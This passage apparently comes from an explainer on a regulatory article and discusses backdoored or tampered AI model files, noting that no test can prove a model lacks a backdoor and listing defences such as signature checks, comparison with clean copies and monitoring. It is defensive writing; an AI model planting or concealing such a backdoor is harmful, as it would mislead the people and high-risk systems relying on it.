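The article doesn't prescribe a test or set an acceptable attack success rate, and no existing test could prove that a model has no backdoor. A developer could reasonably respond by keeping records, checking signatures, comparing components with clean copies and monitoring the system in use. These steps would make it harder to slip a tampered file into a system that reads medical scans, for example. They would do little for someone who downloads an adapter to draw cartoons at home, because that use would not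 normally count as high-risk.
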